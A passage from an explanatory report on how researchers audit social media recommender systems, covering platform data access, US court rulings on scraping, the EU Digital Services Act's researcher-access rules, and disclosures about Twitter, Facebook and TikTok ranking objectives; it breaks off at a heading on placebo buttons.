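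This also affected audits of recommenders. The Horus audit of Twitter, for example, needed every tweet by the accounts its 463 volunteers followed. If each volunteer followed 200 accounts that nobody else followed, and each account tweeted twice a day, the team would have needed about 5.6 million tweets a month. The free programme allowed that many, but the $5,000 tier allows less than a fifth.

In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta still offers researchers its Content Library, but this kind of access depends on the company. Platforms often share only part of the data or withdraw a tool with little notice, according to CSMaP's *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access*.

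Two earlier disputes concerned records of what individual people saw, which no such tool provides. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, arguing that the extension collected data without permission and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. An official at the commission replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

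AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, had volunteers record their Instagram feeds in a similar way. It reported that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin, a finding Facebook disputed. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in 2021 after Facebook threatened it, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so this is one party's account. In both disputes, researchers collected the feeds with the volunteers' consent but without the platform's.

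### What American courts have decided

An American researcher who breaks a platform's terms of service might be sued for breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime, and grounds for a civil suit, to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. For a long time it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate this law.

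Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper classified the types of audit, and other researchers sued the US government over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to test job websites for discrimination using false accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that violating a consumer website's terms isn't by itself a crime under the act. Since the planned research wasn't criminal, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such audits. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a platform from closing the accounts or suing over its terms.

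The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The court did not decide whether a written policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

The leading case on public pages is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, about a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization" under the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, the trial court found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping and its use of false profiles. An auditor can be fairly safe under the anti-hacking law and still lose a lawsuit for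 breach of contract.

X has had limited success with contract claims so far. It sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells public data, and lost partly because of copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). The judge held that X couldn't use contract law to control the copying of posts when its users owned the copyright. The ruling helps researchers who copy public posts, but less so if their software slows a platform's servers.

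The suit closest to research is X's 2023 case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech. X sought compensation for the loss of advertisers who left after reading the reports. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, without ruling that CCDH was entitled to scrape. The judge rejected the contract claim because X was seeking damages for the effects of CCDH's speech, not for harm done by the scraping. The hacking claim, which concerned CCDH's use of someone else's login to a monitoring tool, failed because X hadn't alleged the technical kind of loss that the hacking law covers.

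X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The hearing there is the latest stage reported, and the judges appeared sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One judge questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. A ruling on either ground would protect researchers who publish accurate findings from having to pay for lost advertising, but X's terms would still ban scraping.

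Automated accounts also raise the question of who is accessing the platform. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI tool from shopping on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. Techdirt's *9th circuit* explains the court's reasoning that a person, not the software, does the accessing, though it is difficult to identify which person. That may help volunteers who let an auditor's software browse from their own accounts. It probably helps researchers who run sock puppets less, because they are the obvious candidates for the person doing the accessing.

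### Europe's right to public data

These American rulings limit what platforms can punish, but they don't oblige platforms to provide anything. Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the DSA has required very large platforms to give eligible researchers data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", without undue delay and in real time where technically possible.

Researchers qualify for access to public data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission's decision against X confirms that researchers needn't belong to a university or live in the EU, and that the platform can't charge them. Researchers apply directly to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees many of the largest platforms, explains in *Vetted Researcher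 Data Access* that it can't apply on their behalf. It does handle applications for non-public data, which follow a separate procedure under Article 40(4).

Public data includes posts on public pages and in public groups, along with totals such as views, reactions, shares and comments. The systemic risks, as summarized by Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, include serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. An audit of whether a feed harms teenagers therefore fits the law easily. An audit that only tests whether people get the posts they say they want fits less clearly, although the Commission reads "systemic risks" broadly.

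#### Does it permit scraping?

X argued that Article 40(12) only requires it to supply data, so it could keep banning scraping. The European Commission disagreed. The preamble to the DSA also says that platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using public data, and a contractual ban prevents them from doing so. X had offered to consider exceptions on request, but the Commission ruled that having to ask first causes an undue delay. It also noted that X had never advertised this option and that nobody had used it.

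The Commission's reasoning supports audits of recommenders. It held that automated collection, unlike X's API, lets researchers test how a recommender reacts to specific stimuli, as sock-puppet audits do. But its order covers contractual bans on collecting publicly accessible data. Researchers would need a further argument to show that they may also register accounts under invented names, or that a feed made for one account is "publicly accessible".

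X also objected that allowing researchers to scrape would open its site to commercial scrapers. The Commission answered that X may still use technical checks to identify people who aren't eligible. This is reasonable, but it creates a problem for auditors. Marsh and Seiling expect that X may block researchers who scrape without permission, who would then have to prove their eligibility and might ask X to exempt their IP addresses from blocking. X would then know which accounts belonged to the audit and could treat them differently from other accounts.

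### How platforms have applied the law

X's early record on giving researchers data was poor. Researchers submitted 143 applications between 9 November and 31 December 2023, and X approved none of them before 26 January 2024. It named only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. Marsh and Seiling cite an acceptance rate of 4.7% for May 2024, which they found in the decision. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month, the same as customers who paid $5,000. The old academic limit was ten times as high.

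X often rejected applications because the research wasn't "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. A researcher comparing election campaigns across several continents could fail this test even if the comparison would help explain a European election. The Commission ruled that such research qualifies if it contributes to understanding risks in the EU. X replied that the law was vague and that the Commission had given no guidance. X's objection has some merit, since the DSA was new and no court had interpreted these provisions, but vagueness doesn't explain why X left applicants waiting for months.

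In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers adequate access to data. Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that this was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The rest of the fine was for X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive, so the Commission did not find in this decision that X's recommender harms users.

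In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have the changes audited. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, so it is too early to judge whether it works.

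In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok and Meta had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The companies can contest these findings before any final decision.

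Meta settled other parts of its case on 30 November 2026 by making binding commitments about how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* lists no commitments on researchers' access. The wider investigation continues, and a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) said that platforms hadn't offered strong enough commitments in other areas.

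Regulators have taken years over these cases, which is too slow for anyone studying an election. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, therefore took X to court before Germany's federal election of February 2025. The Berlin regional court ordered X to give the organisation access to public data until shortly after the vote. The emergency order covered a single election and X contested it, so it doesn't establish a general right to sue. Peers notes that the EU's courts haven't settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against platforms, and Marsh and Seiling still find it unclear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal.

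### Britain's proposals

British researchers can use Article 40(12) if they study risks in the EU, but Britain has no working equivalent for studying risks at home. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, concluded in *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* that researchers have fewer data tools than before and face more legal risk when they scrape.

In September 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent group set up by the publicly funded body Smart Data Research UK, published its final report. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the report recommends that the government and regulators clarify the law on scraping public data for research in the public interest, standardize data donation, and create a statutory intermediary, an independent organization that would accredit researchers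 and manage secure access to platforms' data.

Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, thinks guidance on scraping could come soon, and a statutory "safe harbor" protecting researchers who follow set rules could come somewhat later. The intermediary would take longest, although the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government create a framework for researchers' access. The intermediary may also matter most to auditors of recommenders, because it could reach data that platforms hold but neither publish nor include in users' exports. These are still only recommendations, so a British researcher who scrapes a platform has no more protection than before.

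### What public data can show about a personalized feed

Even with unlimited access to public data, auditors wouldn't know who saw what. Suppose TikTok carries 50 videos about extreme dieting, each with 1,000 views. Those views could come from 50,000 people who each saw one video, or from 1,000 people who each saw all 50. The public figures would be the same, but the recommender would have filled people's feeds with dieting videos only in the second case.

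View counts also combine views from ranked feeds, searches, authors' profiles and links on other websites. If an account's views double overnight while those of similar accounts stay level, the platform may have changed its ranking, or a celebrity may have shared a link. Such a jump can justify a closer look at the recommender, but it doesn't show whether users wanted to see the posts.

Public data is more useful when combined with records of individual feeds. It shows what the platform could have recommended, so an auditor can check whether a feed full of political posts merely reflects what people were posting. Collecting public data in real time also preserves posts that later disappear. Some videos in donated TikTok histories had disappeared, and the Commission notes that disinformation and hate speech often do so within weeks.

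## What can vetted researchers obtain under the Digital Services Act?

Article 40(4) of the DSA gives outside researchers a legal route to platform records that aren't public, including who saw each post. A national regulator vets the researchers and then requires the very large platform to share the data with them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure and has been in force since 29 October 2025.

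Researchers have not yet obtained any data through vetted access. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a media scholar's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

### Who may apply, and to study what

Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) lists seven conditions for vetted access. Most of them, such as independence from commercial interests and secure storage, also apply to access to public data. Disclosing a commercial interest doesn't satisfy the independence condition. Vetted applicants must also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. A campaign group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in the public interest. Journalists and freelance researchers can't apply on their own.

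Applicants can be based outside the EU, but they must study a risk within it. Besides harm to wellbeing, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to minors and to "a high level of consumer protection". An auditor who suspects that a feed ignores what users ask for would have to present this as a consumer or wellbeing problem. Researchers can also request data to test platforms' own countermeasures. For example, if a platform tells regulators that its "not interested" button reduces a risk, researchers can ask for data to check whether it does.

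Researchers must also explain why they can't get the data elsewhere. Under the delegated act, evidence that another source is unreliable can justify a request. Karnam and colleagues found that Instagram's exports left out every video their bots had watched in Reels, which would be useful evidence here.

### From application to data

Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can send it to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, but the coordinator in the platform's country always makes the decision. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*, that coordinator was Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time.

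If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying what data the platform must provide, by when and how. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces these grounds. The platform must also propose an alternative. If it disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline mediation, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

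| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reasoned request or refuse | Coordinator | 80 working days |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

*Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) adds these up to a maximum of 175 working days, or nearly nine months. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) gets 150 because it leaves out the steps between the coordinator's answer and the start of mediation. Both figures can be exceeded, because a coordinator can extend the first 80 days by as long as it needs if it gives reasons. A platform can also go to court. The law firm Matheson, which advises companies on the process,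 notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that if a platform thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing, it may have to challenge the request itself under Irish law, within a tight deadline.

The coordinator also decides how the researchers get the data. The platform may send them files, or they may have to work inside a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse records but not take them away. TikTok's page for vetted researchers suggests its own "Virtual Compute Environment" and Dropbox. Under the delegated act, whoever runs a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project and log who opened what. An auditor might reasonably worry about those logs if the audited company runs the environment. The platform may not ban standard analysis tools unless the ban is in the reasoned request.

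### What the records would reveal about ranking

The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request. Three of them bear directly on recommenders.

The first is "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories", meaning what each person was shown and how they responded. With these, an auditor could tell whether 50,000 people each saw one extreme dieting video or 1,000 people each saw 50. The records would cover phones, include posts that people scrolled past, and not be limited to people willing to install an extension. They would describe the output of the ranking objective very well but, like donated histories, wouldn't show why the recommender chose those posts.

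"Data used to personalise recommendations" could go further, depending on what the platform hands over. Suppose it includes the predicted probability of each action and the resulting score, as in the example of the holiday photograph and the jeer. An auditor who didn't know the weights could add a third post, say a prank video with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 2% of a mute, and a score of −0.10. The three posts give three equations:

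0.20 × like + 0.01 × reply + 0.001 × mute = 0.28

0.05 × like + 0.04 × reply + 0.01 × mute = 0.25

0.10 × like + 0.02 × reply + 0.02 × mute = −0.10

The only solution is 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a mute, the example's original weights. Solving for the weights in a formula with fifteen actions, like X's, would take at least fifteen sufficiently different posts, and a platform has billions. The auditor would need the scores from before the recommender adjusts them, for instance to avoid showing the same author repeatedly. But if a company stores its predictions and scores, an auditor with access to them can in effect recover the weights, even if the company never discloses the formula.

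The third example is data on the testing of new features, including "the results of A/B tests". These results cover the metrics a company uses to decide what to launch, which neither a feed nor a scoring formula reveals. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because people opened the app less often in a test, and the public knows this only because somebody described the test. Test results would show how often a company makes that kind of choice.

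The act also entitles vetted researchers to documentation that explains the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. A changelog could have revealed Meta's temporary ranking changes during the 2020 Facebook experiment.

### A request about launches

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video platform has launched changes that made people watch more but like it less. The auditor could ask for a list of every A/B test of the main recommender on EU users over two years. For each test, the platform would describe the change, say whether it launched it, and report the number of users in each group, the effects on daily viewing time and on the share of surveyed users who said they were satisfied, and the margins of error. The tests that didn't lead to a launch matter as much as those that did, as four invented results illustrate.

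| Change tested | Viewing time | Satisfied users | Launched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% | +0.5 points | Yes |
| B | +1.2% | −0.8 points | Yes |
| C | −0.6% | +1.0 points | No |
| D | −0.5% | −0.4 points | No |

A company that cared only about viewing time would have made these four decisions, but A and D would have gone the same way at a company that cared only about satisfaction. B and C are the informative ones. Suppose the company launches a change whenever

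t × (change in viewing time) + s × (change in satisfaction) > 0

where t and s are the importance it gives to each. Launching B implies that s is less than 1.5 times t. Rejecting C implies that s is less than 0.6 times t, so the company wouldn't give up even 0.6% of viewing time for an extra percentage point of satisfied users. With hundreds of tests, an auditor could estimate the ratio properly instead of just bounding it.

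Satisfaction is much harder to measure than viewing time, because few people answer surveys. If each group has a million users, 1% of them respond and about 60% of those are satisfied, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the drop of 0.8 points in test B could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 launches shrinks the margin to about 0.14 points, so the auditor needs the whole list of launches, not just a few notorious cases. More tests won't remove the bias that arises if a change drives dissatisfied people off the app. Those people no longer answer the survey, so satisfaction seems to hold up.

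A clear pattern of launches like B would be stronger evidence of objective misalignment than any audit described so far. Random assignment would show that the changes caused satisfaction to fall, and the launches would show that the company went ahead anyway. The company might have had other reasons for making the changes, such as removing illegal videos, so the descriptions of the changes matter too. Survey answers also capture stated preference rather than considered judgement.

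This request should do fairly well on privacy, since it asks for averages and not for anyone's viewing history. The platform would probably object that the list reveals its product strategy. Or it might reply that it never asked users whether they were satisfied, so it has no data to hand over. That reply would be informative, because the company can't weigh satisfaction in its recommendations if it doesn't measure it.

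### What has happened since October 2025

Very little of this has been tried. Platforms have to publish a data catalogue describing what researchers can request. The first catalogues appeared in November 2025, and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared them. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables that favoured numerical metrics. Zalando, a fashion retailer, had the widest range, which included A/B testing.

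Weller called the catalogues "highly superficial" in September 2026, in Bruns's paraphrase. Earlier that year, LK Seiling and Sophia Graf, two researchers who track access requests, suggested requiring platforms to use a standard format, according to Bruns's *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026). Researchers may request data that a catalogue doesn't list, but this is hard if they don't know the data exists.

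*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the best account of an application. A team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened to applications, and Coimisiún na Meán refused the request on 19 February 2026.

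The application failed five of the seven conditions, although two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team hadn't justified the data and time frames well enough, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Its members worked at universities, but their proof wasn't accepted because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They wrote something like a grant proposal, and they now think an application needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, the month of the refusal. So their case is better evidence of how demanding the procedure is than of whether the regulator is hostile to such research. A small team without legal support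 may well decide not to apply.

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications. On that day the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and that the subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. It doesn't give the number of applications that concerned recommenders. Platforms described their work on catalogues and handling requests, and the Commission noted that it is still responsible for enforcing the duty to provide access. Brandstätter (2026) reported for the news service MLex that, according to an official, no researcher had yet obtained access but regulators were getting closer to granting it.

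Four months later, coordinators had still approved no applications, so researchers had received no data and had no findings from it. By then the standard 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications, so coordinators must have refused or postponed any that the researchers hadn't withdrawn. Bruns notes that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval.

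### Is a prediction "data"?

Annabell points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". She also studied platforms' responses to the Commission's consultation on a draft. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms shouldn't have to create new data, for example by building software to record something they don't currently log.

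Audits of recommenders depend heavily on whether researchers can obtain inferred data, such as a platform's predicted probability that someone will reply to a post. Van de Kerkhof finds it unclear whether the act covers such data or internal policy documents. The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society, reads Article 40(4) as including internal documentation and personalized recommendation histories. Coimisiún na Meán says that researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions. The broader reading seems better, since the act lists data used for personalization among its examples and much of that data is bound to be inferred, but no court has ruled on the question.

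Meta's point is harder to answer because the delegated act lets a platform object that the data doesn't exist. A recommender may calculate scores for hundreds of posts, use them once and discard them, leaving no data for the equations above. The coordinator has to check that the objection is substantiated and may consult independent experts. But van de Kerkhof doubts that the coordinator or the researcher could verify much, because catalogues needn't be complete.

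Researchers can find out what data a platform holds before they apply for it. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), in *The Great Data Standoff*, did this for TikTok using its documentation, its research interface and data exports donated by users. If a field appears in the donated exports, TikTok can't easily deny having it. This method doesn't help with ranking scores, because the exports don't include them.

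### Trade secrets and peer review

Weights and test results are among the data a platform would most want to keep from competitors. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for example by moving it to a secure environment, but they don't justify an automatic refusal. When a platform claims trade secrets, the coordinator has to consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it.

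Vetted researchers have to publish their results, but permission to see the data doesn't settle what they may disclose. A useful result about a ranking objective might be the weight the platform gives to replies, and Digital Services Coordinators haven't yet had to decide whether a researcher may publish such a number. One compromise would be to publish the ratio of two weights, or only the finding that the changes a platform launched lowered user satisfaction on average.

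Checking the result would also be difficult. Coimisiún na Meán says that vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including peer reviewers, and the team needs a new application to use the same data for another project. If the platform disputes the finding, it can reanalyse the data at once, while an independent critic has to start with the 80-working-day application process. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

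### Privacy

Exposure histories are sensitive even without names. A feed full of dieting videos, or of one party's candidates, reveals something about the user's health or politics. And unlike data donors, the people in a platform's records haven't volunteered.

The delegated act doesn't rely on users' consent, but researchers who want personal data must show a basis in the GDPR, such as a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, and an additional one for sensitive categories like health. Working without consent could free such audits from the bias of volunteer samples, and it is also why the security conditions are so strict. Platforms can't refuse on the ground that privacy law forbids sharing, because the DSA legally obliges them to share what a reasoned request specifies.

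A draft would have required coordinators to consult data protection authorities about how researchers get access, but the final act makes this optional. Van de Kerkhof considers this a risk when data goes to universities outside the EU, particularly those under political pressure.

On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines have no section on researchers' access, so they don't settle these questions. But they call on coordinators and privacy authorities to consult each other when one has to judge compliance with the other's rules, which might make consultation more common.

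The EDPB's guidelines say that while a user has chosen the feed that isn't based on profiling, the platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile that user. This protects people who opt out, but it may also leave researchers with less data on the feed they would like to use as a baseline.

### Can researchers order an experiment?

Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to data, but the delegated act doesn't require platforms to run new tests, change anyone's feed or add survey questions. If a company has never tried ranking a feed by users' stated preferences, researchers can't make it do so.

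Researchers may not always need to run a new experiment, because the records of a past A/B test are existing data in which users were already randomly assigned. A control group like the one Twitter kept on the chronological timeline would be valuable to find at another company. An auditor would still be limited to the comparisons the company chose to make and the outcomes it chose to record. For example, Facebook could have tested many ways of ranking posts without asking users about their sleep.

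Researchers could also run the experiment themselves and ask the platform only for the records. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to switch feeds on X but had to rely on participants to upload copies of what they saw. With participants' permission, a vetted team might instead request their exposure histories from the platform, including what they saw on their phones. Under the delegated act, researchers are expected to combine platforms' data with data from other sources. It would be best to apply after the experiment ends, so that the platform doesn't learn whose feeds are under study while the experiment is running. But the platform may have deleted the older records by the time the coordinator decides.

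## What do published code, company documents and regulators' findings show about the objective?

Vetted researchers have not yet received any data, but some information about ranking objectives has become public in other ways. Companies publish code, employees leak documents, and courts and regulators can demand records. Unlike tests of feeds, this material can show which quantity a recommender maximizes, so auditors can use it to check what they have inferred from outside.

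### Twitter's weights

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published much of the code for its recommender. The accompanying notes listed the weights in the recommender's scoring formula as of 5 April. The last column below shows each weight divided by the weight of a like.

| Predicted action | Weight | In likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like the tweet | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet it | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
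| Reply, and the author responds to the reply | 75 | 150 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a tweet | 12 | 24 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a tweet | 11 | 22 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Watch half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Ask to see less, mute or block | −74 | −148 |
| Report the tweet | −369 | −738 |

Twitter's formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. According to the notes, Twitter originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, which meant giving rare actions large weights. For example, if 2% of views led to a like and 0.074% to a reply, each would add about 0.01. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. Twitter had since adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics", but it didn't name those metrics,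 so the published formula doesn't show which goals Twitter used to tune it.

The weights show that Twitter's formula wasn't just maximizing time spent, which mattered only through the two-minute rule and the tiny weight on videos. The formula also penalized displeasure. A 1% chance that someone would mute, block or ask for less lowered a tweet's score by 0.74 points, more than a certain like could raise it. But displeasure counted only if the model predicted that the user would act on it, so a tweet that people disliked and scrolled past lost no points. This fits what Milli and colleagues had found two months earlier, when users rated the political tweets in their ranked timelines lower than those in the chronological ones.

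Twitter did not publish its training data, the trained model, or the code for advertisements and some safety measures. Outsiders can't reproduce a feed without the model, because the weights multiply probabilities predicted by a neural network with about 48 million parameters, which Twitter trained on its users' behaviour. Training the same network on other data will produce different probabilities, and so a different order of tweets. Outsiders also can't verify that Twitter runs the code it published.

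Published code can also mislead. Twitter's first code release contained labels for whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company soon deleted them. The released ranking code didn't use the labels to boost anyone. But a company that tracks how well its owner's tweets perform could reject changes that made those tweets do worse, and the scoring formula wouldn't show this.

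X's 2026 release leaves out the sizes of the weights, so the public knows less about X's current ranking objective than about Twitter's in April 2023.

### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used documents leaked by Frances Haugen to report how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a substantial comment or message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were.

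Facebook's new ranking could give a furious comment as many points as a kind one. The company's researchers warned that it was spreading misinformation and angry posts, especially through reshares. In an April 2020 memo, an employee recorded that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to launch one of the proposed fixes widely if it materially reduced the count of meaningful interactions. The memo is much better evidence of Facebook's priorities than the ranking weights are, because it shows what the company did when the objective conflicted with something else.

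According to The Washington Post's October 2021 account of the leaked documents, Facebook counted the "angry" reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut its weight to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were no less active on Facebook. The old weight had apparently made feeds worse without increasing engagement, which would make it a mistake by Facebook's own standards rather than a sacrifice of users' interests for profit.

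Haugen, who had become a critic of Facebook, chose these documents, so they may not be typical of the company's decisions. Zuckerberg also said publicly in 2018 that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, which does not fit easily with the idea that the company simply wanted more of their time. The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook counted between 2018 and 2020, but weak evidence of what it counts now.

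### A safety change that TikTok withheld

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to stop it from flooding people with harmful content, but kept about 15 million Americans, 10% of its US users, on the old version. Bloomberg reported this in August 2026 from a confidential TikTok document. According to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how much people keep using an app. The experiment lasted up to twelve months.

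TikTok compiled the document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, and a court later sealed it. It reviews the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. Nasca was in the group without the change, and TikTok's reviewers wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". They looked at the 7,563 videos in his feed during his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules. Almost 10% broke TikTok's rules.

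Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, accused TikTok in a letter of withholding the safety measure from some users to find out whether protecting users would hurt its "financial bottom-line" (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then added the experiment to a child-safety lawsuit against the company. She argued that TikTok gave people in such tests an experience it "has made less safe by design" (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

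TikTok said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. In a court filing, it confirmed that these tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

The two sides use different baselines. The 15 million users lost nothing compared with TikTok before the change, but TikTok itself considered their feed more likely to overwhelm them with harmful videos than the feed the other 90% received. The comparison with the other 90% seems more relevant to whether TikTok was serving these users, because the safer feed already existed and the company had judged it good enough for 135 million people.

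#### What a holdout proves about motive

A test like this is called a holdout because the company holds a change back from some users after releasing it to everyone else. Running a holdout is weak evidence of a company's motive. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline for years, and even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would need a control group to test whether a safety change worked.

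The choice of outcome is more revealing, because TikTok measured stickiness and so evidently considered engagement when assessing a safety measure. But a company can measure a loss of engagement and still accept it. How TikTok acted on the result would settle the question. If the safer feed made people use the app less and TikTok extended it to everyone anyway, the test would count in the company's favour. Weakening the change to recover the lost minutes would instead be strong evidence that TikTok put engagement ahead of safety.

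The size of the group is harder to defend. Suppose people's daily time on TikTok has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Comparing 15 million people with 135 million would measure the average effect on daily use to within about two seconds. With a control group of 150,000, the estimate would have been within about 18 seconds, which is surely precise enough for a business decision, and 99% fewer people would have gone without the protection. Larger groups help with studying rare outcomes or small groups of users, so the size would make sense if TikTok was looking for rare harms, but not if it only wanted to know about stickiness.

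The document also can't show that the change would have saved Nasca's life, or even how different his feed would have been. The 73% figure lacks a comparison with similar teenagers who had the new version. TikTok should have been able to make that comparison, because it withheld the change from a fraction of its users. It could also have compared how often people in each group searched for help or reported distress. The holdout that critics condemn may therefore be the best experiment anyone has run on whether such protections work. A vetted researcher could request data from an existing test of this kind if it covered EU users.

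#### Placebo buttons

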